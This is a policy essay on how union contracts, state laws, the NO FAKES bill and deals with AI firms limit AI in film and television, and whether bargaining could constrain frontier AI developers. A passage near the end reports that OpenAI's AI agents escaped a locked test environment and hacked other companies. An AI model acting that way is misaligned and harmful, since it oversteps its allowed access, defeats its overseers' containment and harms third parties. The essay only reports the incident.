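Netflix published guidance for its production partners in August 2025, a month after Sarandos's remarks. IBC reports that Netflix expects partners to disclose any intended use of generative AI. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the principles partners must check. The output must not copy protected material, and the tool must not store or train on production data. The generated material must be temporary and not part of the finished program, and AI must not replace performances or "union-covered work without consent." A partner that cannot confirm all of this must consult Netflix, which may require written approval.

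Netflix's production partners can use AI in a finished program if Netflix agrees. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* reports that Netflix generally accepts AI for developing ideas but wants partners to avoid invented material that viewers could mistake for real events.

The guidance goes further than the union contracts in some ways. Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of them beyond the reach of Hollywood's unions, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. A producer in Argentina has no duties to SAG-AFTRA but has good reason to follow Netflix's instructions. The phrase about union-covered work is also broader than Article 72, which lets a studio generate a script without any writer's consent. But Netflix does not explain there whose consent it means, and a producer might think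 a company's own approval is enough.

The guidance gives workers no way to enforce it. An actor whose performance a producer replaced could complain to Netflix but could not take the guidance to arbitration. Netflix can also rewrite it without bargaining. Mark Lezama, a copyright lawyer at Knobbe Martens, said that the guidance could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk, but that how well it worked would depend on whether partners complied.

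### Jobs for writers and actors

Bill Wolkoff, who writes for *Star Trek: Strange New Worlds*, overstated the new contract's protections when he told Michigan Public in 2024 that it "ensures that AI will not replace writers." He also admitted that he was one of the lucky few Hollywood writers still working.

In April 2025, the WGA reported to members that television writing jobs fell from 3,138 in the 2022-23 season to 1,819 in 2023-24, a drop of 42%. The count covers programs that aired between September and August, so writers had finished some of the work before the strike. It leaves out pilots and the development rooms of series that never aired.

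If a studio used AI to replace some of a show's writers, it would employ fewer writers per series. The table shows the average number of writers per series, calculated from the guild's totals.

| Season | Series under the WGA contract | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019-20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022-23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023-24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

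Most of the jobs were lost because there were fewer series. If average staff size had stayed at its 2022-23 level, the drop from 362 series to 228 would have eliminated about 1,160 jobs, or 88% of those lost. Smaller staffs account for the rest, though the new average of 8.0 writers per series is still slightly above the 2019-20 average, from before ChatGPT existed. Junior writers lost 46% of their jobs and the most senior lost 40%, so junior writers' share of all jobs barely changed. If software had mainly taken over routine work from beginners, one would expect their share to have fallen more. However, an average across all series could hide deep cuts at a few shows.

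The figures for film are more ambiguous. The number of films released under the guild's contract was almost the same in 2024 (197) as in 2022 (198). But 15% fewer screenwriters worked in the first nine months of 2024 than in the same months of 2022, while their total earnings fell by only 6%. Those who worked therefore earned more on average, which could happen if studios hired fewer writers to rework AI drafts. A simpler explanation is that writers finish a script long before the film's release, so studios that cut back on new scripts in 2023 could still have released a full schedule in 2024.

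The number of working film and television writers fell by 19.5% in 2023, to 5,501, and their earnings fell by about 32%, to $1.29 billion, according to a guild report obtained by TheWrap. The decline continued after the strike. *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, WorldPing's summary of a Deadline article, reports that 27% fewer members of the guild's western branch had any earnings in 2025 than at the 2022 peak. If the two counts are roughly comparable, nearly three-quarters of that fall had happened by the end of 2023, when the writers' AI rules had been in force for only three months.

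The evidence on actors is less exact. In October, Fuster (2026) reported in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* that thousands were struggling to pay union dues and qualify for health coverage as work declined. Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, told members that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch." The AI rules can require a producer to pay for a replica's four days of work on a series, but not require a studio to order that series.

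### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

Production began to shrink before the studios could have used much generative AI. The president of the guild's western branch traced the cuts to 2022, when the streaming boom known as peak TV collapsed. In its own analysis, the guild blames the decline of cable, investors' demand for faster profits from streaming, and the companies' refusal to settle the strike sooner, but does not mention AI. The guild had a strong reason to mention it, since it was about to bargain over AI, though it also had reason to blame the studios for a long strike.

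Researchers trying to measure the effect of the AI limits have no similar studios without them for comparison, because the limits took effect at all the major companies at once. The contracts also changed other terms that affect hiring. The 2023 writers' deal introduced minimum staffs for many series, which would raise the number of writers per show, and increased writers' pay, which might lower it. If the average number of writers per show stayed stable, AI might have had no effect, or the staffing rule might have offset a reduction caused by AI.

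The new consent rule on dubbing may offer a better test, because a researcher could compare films that began shooting just before it takes effect in July 2027 with films that began just after. Studios might spoil the comparison by rescheduling shoots around that date, but few would do so just because of dubbing.

Otis College (2026), a Los Angeles art college, tried to separate AI's effect on California's creative jobs from other causes between 2022 and 2025. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew while the creative economy as a whole shrank. The study also used a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in jobs into the part that matches the national economy, the part that matches the industry nationwide, and a local remainder. In that analysis, the losses came mainly from nationwide industry trends and conditions specific to California.

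This is useful evidence against the idea that AI caused the slump, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. If studios across the country used AI to replace some workers, those losses would appear in the study's industry component, mixed with the effects of canceled series. Exposure is also an estimate of how many of a job's tasks software could do, not whether an employer used it. The creative economy includes museums and art schools as well as film sets, and growth in one exposed occupation could hide losses in another.

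*Dream machine* reports that screenwriters' own use of AI rose from about 34% before the strikes to 68% by 2024, and attributes the rise to the guild's rules, which it says removed the stigma. The starting figure is doubtful because ChatGPT was still new when the strikes began, and the paper describes the early use as covert, which makes it hard to count. The explanation is doubtful too. AI use was also rising in many other occupations that had no union rule, and the contract requires writers to get the company's consent to use AI, which makes it an unlikely source of general permission.

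### Work outside the contracts

The unions forbid their members to work for companies that have not signed a contract, so a producer that wants an experienced cast usually has to sign. AI could weaken the pressure to sign, because a company that generates both its script and its characters does not need union members.

Producers can also film abroad. A SAG-AFTRA member who travels may still work under a union contract, but the local cast and writers generally do not. An American studio could therefore commission a series from a foreign company, as Netflix did with *The Eternaut*, and use AI under that country's rules.

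Plenty of evidence shows that work has left Los Angeles, but very little shows that AI rules drove it away. LAist, citing an earlier Otis College study, reported that Los Angeles County's share of American film and television jobs fell from 35% to 27% during 2023. Most of that year passed before either contract took effect, and the contracts apply in Atlanta as well as Los Angeles. The decline has continued. The radio station KFGO reported, without naming a source for the count, that television shoot days in Los Angeles fell from 18,560 in 2021 to 6,582 in 2025.

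Government subsidies are a far stronger reason to move. A 25% rebate on $40 million of local spending is worth $10 million, while evading the pay rule for AI screenplays would save a studio about $103,000. After the directors settled their 2026 contract, studio executives planned to lobby in Washington for a federal tax credit, according to *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* (Fuster, 2026).

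Vertical dramas, which tell a story on phones in episodes of a minute or two, show how a new format can fall outside the usual terms even when production doesn't move elsewhere. Under the 2026 actors' contract, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss terms for these programs if a major company starts making them on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may only publish recommendations for performers to consider in individual negotiations. For now, according to the Association of Talent Agents, the programs fall under a side agreement for online productions that leaves pay to negotiation and omits some of the normal terms. A replica of an actor in a vertical drama might therefore cost much less, because the daily rate that sets its price could be lower.

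Much online video is made without a union contract. In November 2025 dozens of writers, editors and graphic artists at Theorist Media, which makes popular YouTube programs, asked their employer to recognize a union, according to WGA's *Press Room*. If they win a contract, it could include AI terms, but the guild would have to negotiate such terms one employer at a time, which is much slower than bargaining with the AMPTP. People who make videos alone have no employer to bargain with.

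The AI uses that studios have disclosed may most affect effects artists, designers and crew, who have weaker protection than writers and actors. Under the 2024 contract of IATSE, the main union for film crews, studios can require employees to use AI tools but cannot require them to write prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee. Many effects artists work for outside companies and have no union contract. A post from Duke University argues that more awards bodies should require demonstrable human authorship, as the film Academy has begun to do, and name the permitted uses of AI. Such rules would also reach producers who have not signed a union contract, though mainly those who hope to win awards.

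### State laws that extend consent

California and New York have given people outside the unions some of the protection that actors won in 2023. California's AB 2602 applies to anyone who agrees to perform personal or professional services, including non-union actors and online presenters. If a contract clause lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would have done in person, the law makes that clause unenforceable unless it includes "a reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The wording is nearly the same as in SAG-AFTRA's contract. The law applies to new performances recorded since January 1, 2025, so it can make older clauses unenforceable, such as those that let a producer use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice."

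The clause can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated the replica license for the performer and the terms are clearly stated and signed, or if a union contract covers replicas. AB 2602 therefore leaves SAG-AFTRA members with roughly what their contract gives them. For other performers, it is weaker than the contract because it sets no minimum payment. A producer can describe a replica's role in detail, offer $50 for it and satisfy the law. New York adopted a very similar rule, also effective January 2025.

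California's AB 1836 requires companies to get the rights holder's consent before using a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film, program or recording, for 70 years after the person's death. A company that fails to do so owes at least $10,000, or the actual damages if they are higher. Earlier California law had largely exempted films. AB 1836 applies even to producers who never signed a union contract, and it lets heirs sue. Its exceptions for parody, criticism and biographical work resemble those in the actors' contract. But it covers only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value, so the family of a little-known actor may still depend on the contract. New York has protected dead performers from digital replicas since 2021, for 40 years after death, and strengthened its consent rules in December 2025.

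New York has also passed a law on synthetic performers in advertisements, which took effect in June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Advertisers that knowingly use a generated person who does not resemble any identifiable person must disclose it conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements and many advertisements for films, programs and games.

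The New York law's definition of a synthetic performer is close to the one in the actors' contracts. The law requires advertisers to tell viewers when a commercial uses one, but not to pay performers. The union's commercials contract instead requires a payment to the benefit funds, with no notice to viewers. The law also covers advertisers that have no union contract, and commercials with an entirely synthetic cast, for which the union has no fixed price. The law's fine is smaller than the $1,538.72 that many advertisers owe under the contract for a single synthetic performer, so its effect will depend on whether companies fear the public's reaction to an AI label.

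### The federal NO FAKES bill

State laws leave gaps where states have not acted. The NO FAKES Act would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. People and companies could be liable for making or distributing unauthorized replicas. An actor could bring a claim against a stranger who cloned her voice from a podcast, or a website that spread the result, while the union contracts let her bring claims only against the producers that signed them.

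Like the film contracts, the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act required a reasonably specific description of a replica's intended use, but it also limited an adult's license to ten years, which the contracts do not. Neither requirement applied to licenses under union contracts that address replicas. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that the 2026 version adds a counter-notice procedure for people who want to contest the removal of their material, and protects nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions from liability for noncommercial work. Tech Jacks Solutions expects the bill to create a national minimum but considers its effect on existing state laws unsettled. Like the consent laws in California and New York, the bill would not help an actor who lost a role to a character not based on any identifiable person, and it would not set a wage for a replica.

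The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Earlier versions had never reached a committee vote. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 30, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it alone, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, but that does not defeat the bill. It still needs to pass an ordinary vote in the Senate and another in the House before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

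## Agreements made directly with AI companies

The contracts with studios, advertisers and game companies bind businesses that use AI. A studio can follow every term while the company that makes its software copies films and voices from the internet. Since 2024 SAG-AFTRA has also dealt directly with AI companies, signing contracts with three small voice companies and issuing a joint statement with OpenAI in October 2025. Disney negotiated its own license with OpenAI two months later.

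### Replica Studios and Narrativ

In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an Australian company that made synthetic voices for games, films and online courses. One part of the agreement covered recording an actor and creating a digital replica, and the other covered licensing the replica for a game, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*. The actor received a standard union fee for the recording session.

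The union told members that the agreement had "industry-leading protections" and that voiceover performers had approved it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that many performers replied on social media that nobody had consulted them. The union published the full terms after the backlash. The actors had good reason to want a say, because SAG-AFTRA was still negotiating with the large game companies over the same kind of replica, and any terms it accepted from a small firm might have influenced those talks.

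Replica shut down on June 30, 2025. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reports that the company blamed a competitive market and its failure to become profitable. The article also says Replica struggled to raise money while ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Microsoft invested heavily in synthetic speech. Nothing in the article suggests that the union's terms caused the failure, but paying actors for recordings is a cost that competitors avoid if they take recordings from the internet.

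Narrativ, which signed with the union in August 2024, runs an online marketplace where advertisers can hire an actor's voice replica for audio commercials. Actors list the products they won't promote and the lowest rate they will accept, which can't be below the union minimum. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on Narrativ explains that before each commercial, the advertiser must name the product and send the actor the script, and may use the replica only if the actor accepts. This consent is much more specific than the consent in the film contracts, which an actor can give for a whole film when taking the job.

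Narrativ must take commercially reasonable steps to keep the recordings and replicas secure and delete them when an actor leaves. It may not use them to train a foundational model, meaning a general voice model that other products build on. The union can take violations to arbitration under its audio commercials contract.

Two union committees approved these terms, including one made up of members who regularly work in commercials. In SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*, Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that not everyone would be interested, but said that those who were "now have a safe option." The terms expired on March 31, 2025, according to the Joint Policy Committee's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract*. It is unclear whether the parties renewed them or whether Narrativ still operates.

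### Ethovox and payment for training

The contract with Ethovox, which the union announced in October 2024, covers the training of a general voice model. Such a model learns how people speak from many recordings, and its output should not sound like any one of the speakers. A developer can then train it further on one actor's speech to produce a replica of that actor's voice. The replica rules in the union's other contracts would not help the people whose recordings trained the general model, because nobody could recognize their voices in its output.

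Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024), Ethovox pays performers at least $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each additional half hour. It also pays them 3.6% of its gross revenue from the model, divided among them according to how many hours of each person's audio the model contains. Benefit contributions add 18.75% to both payments.

Suppose 250 actors each record for four hours, and the finished model earns $5 million in a year. Each actor receives $1,451 for the session and $720 from the $180,000 revenue share. The model would have to earn about $10 million before an actor's share matched the session fee. That is a modest return for helping to build software that might replace voice actors, but the film and television contracts guarantee no payment for training.

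Ethovox may also use old recordings if the performer, or a dead performer's estate, consents in writing and receives at least a one-hour session fee. The same revenue share applies.

Performers consent for as long as Ethovox uses the model. If the company sells the model or transfers its right to license it, their consent lapses until the buyer agrees to the union's terms and SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer. The union has "complete and sole discretion" over approval, whereas under the 2026 film contracts it may not unreasonably withhold approval of a company that takes over a replica. A buyer that went ahead without approval would own a model trained on recordings it had no permission to use. For a start-up whose main asset is its model, this comes close to giving the union a veto over a sale.

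The union can also check the payments, because Ethovox must report its revenue from the model every quarter and open its unredacted financial records within 90 days of a request. A late revenue payment carries a 5% penalty, and once the union complains, further monthly penalties can eventually double the debt. Ethovox must also take commercially reasonable steps to prevent theft or misuse of the model, and tell the union and the affected performers if it learns of a breach. The screenwriter who never learned that a chatbot had drafted the material she was assigned has no comparable rights to records or penalties.

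Some of these rights are limited. The union can take a dispute over the contract's meaning to arbitration only if $250,000 or less is at stake. If Ethovox earned more than about $6.9 million and refused to pay any of the revenue share, the union's claim would exceed that limit, though individual performers could still bring their own smaller claims. The contract is also "non-citable and non-precedential," so SAG-AFTRA could not easily cite it as a precedent in a dispute with another company.

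Ethovox was an unusually willing partner because, according to SAG-AFTRA, voice actors own and manage it. Its agreement to share revenue is therefore weak evidence of how a company with outside investors would respond. The contract was due to expire on October 31, 2025, unless the parties extended it, and it is unclear whether they did or whether Ethovox still operates. The company appears to have to share revenue for as long as it uses the model, but its right to make new models from the recordings seems to end with the contract.

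### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on September 30, 2025, with an app that let people put themselves into short videos. A real person's face or voice was supposed to be available only if that person had opted in, while copyrighted characters were available unless their owners opted out.

OpenAI's opt-out rule for characters angered much of Hollywood. Talent agencies and studios told clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade group, wrote in an open letter that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility. SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members that "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*. Crabtree-Ireland told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every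 use of their material, according to Michigan Public.

OpenAI made concessions on characters within days. On October 3, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give characters' owners more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness," and said the company would try sharing some revenue with them. He warned that some videos that should be blocked might still get through.

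The rule for real people had already failed by then. Users had generated videos with the face and voice of *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 he, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. The full text appears in SAMDB's *Association of Talent Agents, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency also Join*. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its "guardrails," the filters that block certain requests and results. It promised to respond quickly to complaints, and all the parties endorsed the NO FAKES bill.

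Cranston and the union obtained better enforcement of OpenAI's existing opt-in policy. The parties did not explain how the filters had changed or how anyone outside the company could check them. Their statement did not address training, and it did not require OpenAI to remove anyone's performances from the model or pay for having used them.

The joint statement would have been very hard to enforce. It set no term, penalty or schedule for answering complaints, and it had no arbitration clause. SAG-AFTRA could not have filed the kind of grievance it can bring against a studio, because OpenAI had not signed a collective agreement and did not employ the actors whose faces appeared in the videos. A performer could still have sued over a particular video under state law, but that right did not come from the statement. Astin, the union's president, seems to have recognized the problem. He welcomed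 the outcome but said the policy "must be durable" and called for putting the protections into law.

Still, OpenAI had reasons to keep the promise. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes it as a response to alarm across Hollywood, whose studios and agencies OpenAI was trying to win over. The United Talent Agency had called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent, credit or compensation "exploitation, not innovation," according to MPR News (2025). Breaking a public commitment made alongside that agency would have been embarrassing, and perhaps expensive if it had put off a partner such as Disney. But this pressure depended on people noticing violations and on OpenAI continuing to care what Hollywood thought.

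On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora to concentrate its staff and computing power on other work. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled outside developers' access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

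OpenAI reportedly closed Sora because of a shortage of computing power and its other priorities, so the actors should not be credited with ending it. The closure also left their agreement with little to apply to, because the opt-in policy in the joint statement was specific to Sora 2. Altman had earlier written in a blog post that OpenAI would apply what it learned from Sora consistently across its products, but this was only a stated plan.

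### Disney's license

Disney had much more to offer OpenAI than the union did. On December 11, 2025, the two companies announced a three-year license that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney would stream a selection of the videos on Disney+, buy OpenAI's services for its own business and invest $1 billion in the company. The two sides still had to negotiate the final agreements (OpenAI, 2025).

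The license covered "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded every performer's likeness and voice. A user could have asked for an illustrated Iron Man, but not the face of the actor who plays him in the films. The license also covered Darth Vader, but not James Earl Jones's voice, which *Fortnite* had used seven months earlier. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, presented the exclusion as one reason the deal was good for human artists, according to Fortune (2025).

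Disney may have had little choice about the exclusion because, although it owns its characters, its contract with SAG-AFTRA generally requires an actor's consent before it uses the actor's replica in something new. Getting consent from the casts of dozens of films for videos that anyone could write would have been slow and expensive, and many actors would probably have refused. If that was the reason, the contract indirectly limited an AI developer's product, because Disney could not license the replicas without the actors' consent.

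Disney and OpenAI contacted SAG-AFTRA and promised to respect performers' rights under their contracts and the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal to bring Disney characters to Sora and ChatGPT*, and the union said it would monitor the deal. The Writers Guild's two branches objected much more strongly. They said the deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work," TechInformed reported, and planned to ask Disney how far users' videos would draw on members' writing. Studios own most of the scripts and the characters in them, so Disney could license a character without asking the person who first wrote it.

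Writers could not have expected much money from the Disney deal either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that Disney was to receive warrants (rights to buy OpenAI stock) and no cash licensing fee. Even if the guild had won a percentage of such fees, it would have had to argue over what the warrants were worth. When Ethovox accepts something other than money for a license, its contract gives performers their usual share of the estimated value.

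It is less certain whether the license limited training. *Disney Signs $1 Billion OpenAI Deal, Licenses 200+ Characters To Sora Platform* (2025), a brief item from the radio station 92.9 The Wave, reported that the deal prohibited OpenAI from training its models on Disney's content, but the companies' announcement does not mention a prohibition. According to a separate article in Fortune (2025), law professor Matthew Sag saw access to data as one of OpenAI's motives, writing that "Google has YouTube; OpenAI now has the Magic Kingdom." If the radio station was right, this agreement gave OpenAI permission to show the characters but no new training data.

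Sag's other explanation, that the deal was a hedge against Hollywood's lawsuits, would make sense for both companies. Disney was already suing Midjourney, and a license would have made OpenAI a much less likely target. It would also have helped Disney in court, where Disney could cite OpenAI as a developer that had agreed to a license. According to Storyboard18's *Disney–OpenAI partnership grants one year of exclusivity before opening doors to rivals* (2025), Iger told CNBC that only the first year was exclusive, so Disney could sign other developers later.

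The deal ended along with Sora in March 2026, and a source told Axios that no money had been paid. According to The Decoder, a Disney spokesperson said the company respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and wanted to keep working with AI platforms. Disney could ask for the same exclusion in its next license, and its contract with the actors gives it a reason to. But the deal with OpenAI ended too early to show how well OpenAI would have kept actors' faces out of videos of the characters they play.

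### What gave each developer a reason to agree

The table compares what each company stood to gain with what it accepted.

| Agreement | Why the developer agreed | What it accepted | What the limit applied to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica Studios, 2024 | Union actors for its voice library | Union pay and licensing terms | Individual replicas | Company closed in June 2025 |
| Narrativ, 2024 | Union actors for its advertising marketplace | Consent to each commercial, deletion, no training of a general model | Individual replicas and recordings | Expired in March 2025; renewal unclear |
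| Ethovox, 2024 | Recordings to build its model | Revenue share, audits, union approval of a buyer | The model | Due to expire in October 2025; extension unclear |
| OpenAI joint statement, 2025 | Bad publicity and legal risk | Stronger filters for faces and voices | Sora's output | Sora app closed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Disney, 2025 | Famous characters, investment, less legal risk | No performers' likenesses or voices | The videos users could make | Ended in March 2026 |

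Ethovox accepted the strongest terms, partly because it came to the union before it had built its model and needed actors to record in a studio. The actors were its employees for that work, so SAG-AFTRA could bargain for them in the usual way. OpenAI already had a working model when Cranston complained. The union could embarrass the company or support lawsuits against it, but it could not withhold anything that Sora needed to run.

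Developers have practical reasons to prefer limits on output. A filter can block one actor's name or face without affecting the rest of the product, and the developer can adjust it at any time. Removing an actor's influence from a trained model is much harder. The surest method is to retrain the model without the actor's recordings, which for a large video model would cost far more than any filter.

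Actors may also care more about output in the short term. Cranston's complaint was about videos that used his face, and a good filter would have solved that. But it would not have helped lesser-known performers whose work may have been used to train the model on how people move and talk, since users rarely prompt for them by name. Those performers would need something closer to the Ethovox terms, and the developer would have far less reason to agree to them.

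Even Ethovox's limits concern whose recordings go into the model, who may own it and who shares the income. The contract leaves the company free to decide how capable the model should be and when to release it.

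## Whether bargaining could limit frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, decide what to build and when to release it. Those decisions could affect millions of people who have no contract with the developer. A union, a customer or a rival might try to bargain over them, but each would lack much of what made the Hollywood contracts possible.

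### The conditions behind the Hollywood contracts

Five conditions helped the writers and actors win limits on AI:

- A few large employers negotiated together.
- The workers could stop production by striking.
- The unions wanted to limit uses that a contract could define.
- Studios had their own reason to keep human writers, because copyright requires a human author.
- The contracts expired every few years, so the parties could revise them.

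Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train frontier models, but they have no equivalent of the AMPTP to bargain for them as a group, and American employers can refuse to negotiate jointly. A union would probably have to win a contract at one developer first, and that developer could reasonably object that its rivals would go ahead without the limit.

A strike would also work differently, because a released AI model can keep answering users while the people who made it are on strike. But in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, says that the systems need continuous maintenance and that developers "cannot afford strikes." A long strike would delay the next model, because few people know how to build one. Strikers would have more power over training than over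 the use of models already on sale. That power may not last, and DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they wanted to unionize before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

Developers already write rules against particular uses of their models, such as mass surveillance. Limits on training are harder to write. The amount of computing power a developer uses is easy to measure, but a more efficient method could produce a more dangerous model with less of it. A limit based on the model's abilities would address the danger more directly, but the parties would have to agree on tests for abilities that no model had yet shown. A ban on release would still let the developer use the model inside the company.

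Copyright gives developers less reason than studios to keep people at work. Code that AI writes alone may lack copyright too, but a developer can keep its code secret, whereas a studio has to release its films. Accidents give developers a different reason for caution. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. But this caution may fade, unlike the copyright problem, which studios face with every script.

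Renewal every three or four years would be too slow. A contract with a developer could include a reopener, a clause that lets either side demand new talks before the contract expires. The union would also need the right to strike during those talks, because otherwise the developer could stall until the contract expired.

### What developers' employees have won

Researchers are scarce, so they can hurt a developer by leaving. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. They managed this without a union. But they used their power to reinstate him rather than to limit AI development, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employees' shares.

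In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. That promise was only company policy, and Google abandoned it in 2025. A collective agreement containing the same promise would have bound Google until the agreement expired.

The reversal helped start a union drive at Google DeepMind in London. The workers want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, a statement from Britain's Communication Workers Union (CWU). The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 employees, Fortune (2026) reported. In May Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through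 a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

At the start of December, some 1,200 employees had not yet voted. Steinhorn's account is sympathetic to the organizers and relies largely on them, but it also reports management's best legal argument, that the union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours.

The British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, largely supports management. If an employer refuses to recognize a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal, which can order a ballot. The union wins if most of those voting support it, so if 400 of the 1,200 employees voted, 201 votes would be enough. But recognition won this way covers only "pay, hours and holidays." Google could also negotiate over military projects, but it would have no duty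 to do so.

British law has become more helpful to unions in other ways. After a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let Prospect, another union, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Easier recruitment could give the DeepMind organizers more members, who could persuade Google to discuss subjects that the law leaves out.

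Public criticism has already had some effect. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now intends to amend those clauses, including in existing contracts.

### Decisions that American employers can keep to themselves

American law would create a similar problem. Employers must bargain over working conditions, but the Supreme Court has excluded many decisions about how to run a business from that duty.

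In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained first. Justice Potter Stewart agreed but wrote separately that employers had no duty to bargain over decisions at "the core of entrepreneurial control," such as investing in labor-saving machinery.

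In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court drew on Justice Stewart's concurrence in *Fibreboard* (1964). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the workers there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, only over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay. For decisions of this kind, an employer has to bargain only if bargaining would benefit labor relations more than it would burden the business. The Court also gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly.

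A decision to train or release a model closely resembles a choice of product. A union could ask a developer to delay a release, but the developer could refuse to discuss it, and the union could not lawfully hold up a contract by insisting. The writers had a stronger claim because a studio that replaces them with software resembles the manufacturer in *Fibreboard*, although studios could cite Stewart's remark about machinery in response. Employees at a frontier developer would have a better legal claim to bargain over threats to their own jobs than over risks to the public.

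The union could still demand rules about its members' own work, such as a ban on punishing anyone who refuses a project or reports a danger, or a minimum amount of time for safety staff to test each model. Such rules could slow a developer. If half of the people able to run a large training job refused to work on it, the company might have to postpone the job, but if only a few refused, their colleagues could do it instead.

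Some of the most influential people at a developer could not take part in bargaining. Federal labor law does not protect supervisors' right to unionize, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy from that protection. A lead researcher who directs a team might fall into either group.

### The pacing letter and the dismissals at OpenAI

On July 28, 2026, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. When Willison (2026) wrote about the statement a few days later, it had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

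Workers at competing companies supported the letter, and any joint bargaining would need such support. But the signers did not demand a concession from their employers or threaten to stop work. OpenAI could endorse the idea without delaying anything, because its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

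In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July hacking incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged others from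 disagreeing openly.

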